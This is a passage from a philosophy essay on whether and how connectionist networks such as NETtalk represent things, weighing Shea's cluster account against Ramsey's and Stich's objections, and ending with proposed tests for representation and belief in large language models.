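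This resemblance does some work. A hidden unit's summed input is large when the incoming spectrum has the same shape as its weights, so each unit acts as a filter for one colour. But backpropagation makes some resemblance to the inputs almost inevitable. Each training step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the input pattern, so after many steps

final weights = starting weights + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_n x_n

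where each x is a training input and each c depends on the errors. The weights are a mixture of the inputs, plus a small random remainder. In NETtalk the inputs are windows of letters. The 203 weights into a hidden unit would therefore resemble a mixture of spellings, which supports the letter reading, if anything.

The hidden patterns have the opposite problem: they resemble too many things. The arrangement of Rosenberg's vowels matched their spellings as well as their tongue positions, and the lamps would preserve every resemblance the patterns have. We could say that the pattern for the "th" in "thesis" is an error if it lies where the voiced sound belongs. But we would already need to know which place belongs to which sound, and exchanging labels between phonemes showed that the distances between patterns don't always settle this.

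Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, agree that resemblance alone isn't enough for representation. In their view, a system represents only if it has a mechanism that can refer to something, identify its characteristics and evaluate the information about it, for instance by comparing several sources and detecting inconsistencies. A typewriter responds to what someone types, but it is "entirely oblivious to the contents". The synthesiser that receives NETtalk's phonemes seems equally oblivious. The trained network can't detect its mistake about "thesis" either, because it computes an output and stops.

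During training, however, a program compares each output with the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suggest that in human learning this "teacher" could be an internal model of the desired behaviour. By Mamak and Miłkowski's standard, the network and its teacher together are a better candidate for representing sounds than the network alone. But the standard may be too strict, because a child who reads "thesis" with the wrong "th" has misread the word even if she has no way of noticing.

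### Shea's clusters

Shea gives the most detailed account of content for networks like NETtalk in his 2003 thesis and in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). Trained networks often handle new inputs correctly. The weights fully determine each answer, but they differ too much between networks to explain what successful networks have in common. Shea argues that clusters of activation patterns in the hidden layer can explain this shared success. When the pattern for a new input falls in an existing cluster, the later layer responds to it as it does to the training inputs whose patterns are in that cluster. The answer is correct because the new input shares some property with those inputs that matters for the task.

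To find a cluster's content, an investigator runs the training samples through the finished network and keeps only those it classifies correctly. Grouping the activation patterns for these samples by distance gives the clusters. The investigator then looks for a property that the samples in one cluster share and that distinguishes them from the samples in the others. This property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to the properties that the outputs represent. The cluster represents that the current input has this property.

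Without the relevance condition, the method would allow absurd contents. Shea points out that if one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones, the first could stand for "red or blue or green or yellow" and the second for "red or blue or green or purple". He excludes such combinations by allowing only properties that can enter into natural laws. He says that determining which properties those are is a general problem in metaphysics, and he doesn't defend a theory of it.

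The relevance condition also excludes some shortcuts. The position of the pixel that Dujmović and colleagues added to their pictures is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a cat, so Shea's rule would not make it the content of a cluster, even though the networks responded to it. Shea discusses a similar story, in which a network learned to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but failed on a new batch. The photographer had apparently taken all the pictures with tanks in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. The researchers never published the result, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

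For NETtalk's main division, between vowels and consonants, the rule gives roughly the expected content. The samples on one side of the tree stand for vowel sounds, which distinguishes them from the samples on the other side and is relevant to which phoneme is correct. Rosenberg's analysis provides some evidence that this explanation extends to new inputs, because his vowel and consonant groups came from words outside the training set. The reading that the patterns stand for vowel letters is weaker if silent vowels fall outside the vowel group. The reading that they stand for tongue positions again does as well as the sound reading. The two may describe the same property, since a vowel is partly defined by the tongue position used to make it.

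The correctly classified training samples determine which property a cluster represents, so the network misrepresents a later input that falls in the cluster without having that property. Suppose the hidden layer has a cluster for the voiced "th", and the pattern for a new word, "thesis", falls in it. The "th" in "thesis" is unvoiced, so the hidden layer misrepresents the sound, and the output will probably be wrong too. The output can also be wrong when the hidden layer is right, as when a network in the babbling stage correctly treats the a of "gave" as a vowel but outputs the wrong vowel.

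Shea identifies contents by clusters, regardless of how the clusters are arranged. In Townsend's experiments, networks that recognised the same faces could arrange them differently. Those networks could share contents on Shea's account, but on a resemblance theory they would represent different things because their arrangements differ.

Bullinaria's reading network is a harder case for Shea's account, because it pronounced "pint" correctly even though the word's hidden-layer pattern fell among those for words with a short i. Shea allows for lucky cases in which an error in the hidden layer leads to a correct output, but "pint" can't be one of them because it was a training word that the network got right. It therefore helps to define the cluster, so the samples in the cluster don't all have a short i. The cluster's content would have to be something weaker, such as "spelled like words that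 usually have a short i". That might describe the cluster fairly, but it doesn't explain how the network pronounces "pint".

The example also counts against Shea's claim that the next layer must treat patterns that are close together similarly. If a weight is large enough, a small difference between two patterns can produce different vowels. Shea accepts that positions within a cluster may matter to later processing, and allows for a finer level of vehicles where they do. If there were enough of these exceptions, much of the explanation would come from that finer level.

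The account also depends on the outputs already having content. Shea derives that content from the modeller's intentions and acknowledges that the hidden layer's content is derivative. If NETtalk's outputs had only ever represented lamps, its clusters would have represented lamps too. For animals, he suggests that evolved functions could replace the modeller's intentions. He also describes NETtalk as having one output unit for each phoneme, which is true of Rosenberg's version but not of the standard network. The feature code still fits the account, because a cluster of output patterns can stand for a phoneme even when no single unit does.

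### Ramsey's objection

In a coin-operated drinks machine, a coin of the right weight moves a lever, which releases a drink. The lever responds reliably to a condition and has a useful effect, but saying that it represents coins adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that much talk of representation in connectionism is like this. The claim that the mind uses representations should be one that could turn out to be false. But if every internal state that responds to certain inputs counts as representing them, a purely mechanical theory of the mind becomes "virtually inconceivable", since any mechanism has such states.

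Ramsey compares representations in newer theories of the mind to the celestial spheres in Copernicus's astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth, and a solid sphere explained how they kept their positions. Once the Earth rotated and the stars stood still, the sphere was no longer needed to explain this, but astronomers kept it. Ramsey thinks that symbols do explain something in theories that treat the mind as a conventional computer, but that connectionists mostly use the word "representation" for things that don't play that explanatory role. He concludes that connectionists misdescribe an important part of their models, not that the models are false.

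Ramsey had made a related point about weights in 1997, in a passage that O'Brien and Opie quote. A rule in a conventional program can encode a command for a specific step, whereas a trained network stores all its knowledge across all its weights, and no single weight encodes a particular command. O'Brien and Opie answer by pointing to the match between weights and colour spectra. That match would satisfy Ramsey's demand only if calling the weights "representations of red" explained more than saying that they produce a large sum for spectra of a certain shape, and the arithmetic already seems to explain the large sum.

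Shea's better answer is that content explains how a network succeeds with new inputs. A list of weights and activations can predict each output, but it leaves out what the new words have in common with the old ones. Ramsey could reply that the lever also works with new coins, because they weigh the same as the coins its maker tested it with. We can explain this by a property of the coins and a mechanism that responds to it, without appealing to representation.

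The lever can also seem to make a mistake, as when someone drops in a metal washer of the right weight and the machine releases a drink. We call this a mistake because of the owner's purposes, not because of anything about the lever itself. NETtalk's case is stronger to the extent that "vowel" describes an intermediate step that the designers didn't specify, that recurs in networks with different weights, and that later units combine with other information. Whether this is enough for representation may depend partly on where we draw the line, but Ramsey is right that a reliable response alone is not enough.

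### Which parts, and from when?

*The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reviews a book by the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark had argued that networks like NETtalk can acquire entirely new powers of representation. The initial weights are random and represent nothing, so learning can't consist of combining concepts the network already has. Stich agreed about the random weights but complained that Clark never explained which parts of a trained network represent, what they represent, or when they start to do so. He also asked how a network could misrepresent a pattern it had learned to recognise.

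Researchers have proposed nearly every part of a network as the answer to the question of which parts.

| Vehicle | Who treats it this way | "Thesis" with a voiced "th" |
|---|---|---|
| a single hidden unit | Berkeley | a unit's activation falls in the wrong band |
| a position among other patterns | Churchland, O'Brien and Opie | the pattern lies too near those for "these" |
| a cluster of patterns | Shea | the pattern falls in the cluster for the voiced sound |
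| the weights into a hidden unit | O'Brien and Opie | the weights match the wrong spellings |

These descriptions could all be true of the same mistake, so the choice between them has to depend on which one explains more. Shea chooses clusters because different networks can share them. That reason doesn't exclude positions, which different networks can also share.

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses connectionist networks to argue that a new representation can develop in a way that the meanings of earlier representations don't explain. This supports Clark against the view, associated with Fodor, that we learn concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, which we need other concepts to state. In NETtalk, training would form the vowel cluster from random weights.

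But Shea's method defines clusters by the samples that a network classifies correctly after training. In the babbling stage, NETtalk distinguished vowels from consonants but produced the same vowel for every vowel, so the only vowel samples it classified correctly were those for that one. At that stage, the method would give the cluster a content narrower than "vowel", even though the network could do little else than separate vowels from consonants. Shea could relax the definition to count samples whose output was at least a vowel.

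Stich also asked whether a network represents something to a greater degree as it becomes more accurate. If so, its representations differ from the symbols in a conventional theory, which either stand for something or don't. One reply separates content from accuracy. A cluster can form gradually and have vague edges, and the network can get better at placing words in it, while the standard for correct placement stays the same. This reply works well late in training, but near the start, when the patterns have only begun to separate, there may be no definite answer.

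### Criteria for language models

Philosophers have turned some of these requirements into tests for language models. Harding's criteria are information, use and possible misrepresentation. A probe tests for information, and removing the property from the activations tests for use. To test for misrepresentation, an investigator gives a pattern the wrong value of the property and checks whether the model behaves as though the input had that value. In NETtalk, an investigator could give the hidden pattern for the "th" in "thesis" the voicing of the "th" in "these" and check whether the output becomes the voiced "th".

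The tests are demanding. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) exchanged "spider" and "ant" in Claude, which shows what passing the tests might look like, and it is natural to say that the altered pattern misrepresented the animal. The tests can show that a state plays the part a representation of voicing would play, but only on the assumption that the inputs have something to do with voicing. The network with beads and lamps would pass the same tests as NETtalk, because its activations are identical and the investigator could label the strings of beads "voiced" and "unvoiced".

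Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four conditions for an internal state of a language model to count as something like a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a model that treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across different subjects. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its output. Coherence is a serious obstacle in practice. In earlier work, the same researchers found that probes trained to recognise true statements could fail when "not" was added to the statements.

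Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records an AI's important attitudes over time. Existing methods do only part of this. A sparse autoencoder may show which concepts are active, but not how they fit together into a proposition, or whether the model believes it, doubts it or is only considering it.

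Standards for belief also raise again the question of what makes a state wrong. Shea's method can assign contents to the hidden layers only after the outputs have contents. In the first stage of a language model's training, the correct output is the word or piece of a word that came next in a text. If the text repeats a popular myth, the training program rewards the model for predicting the myth, so a false sentence can be a correct output. By that standard, a hidden state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones would count as representing truth only to the extent that truth is relevant to what people write. Later training often rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes approve of falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition instead compares the state with the facts. This is a reasonable test, but the investigator chooses the standard, which may differ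 from the one that shaped the model.
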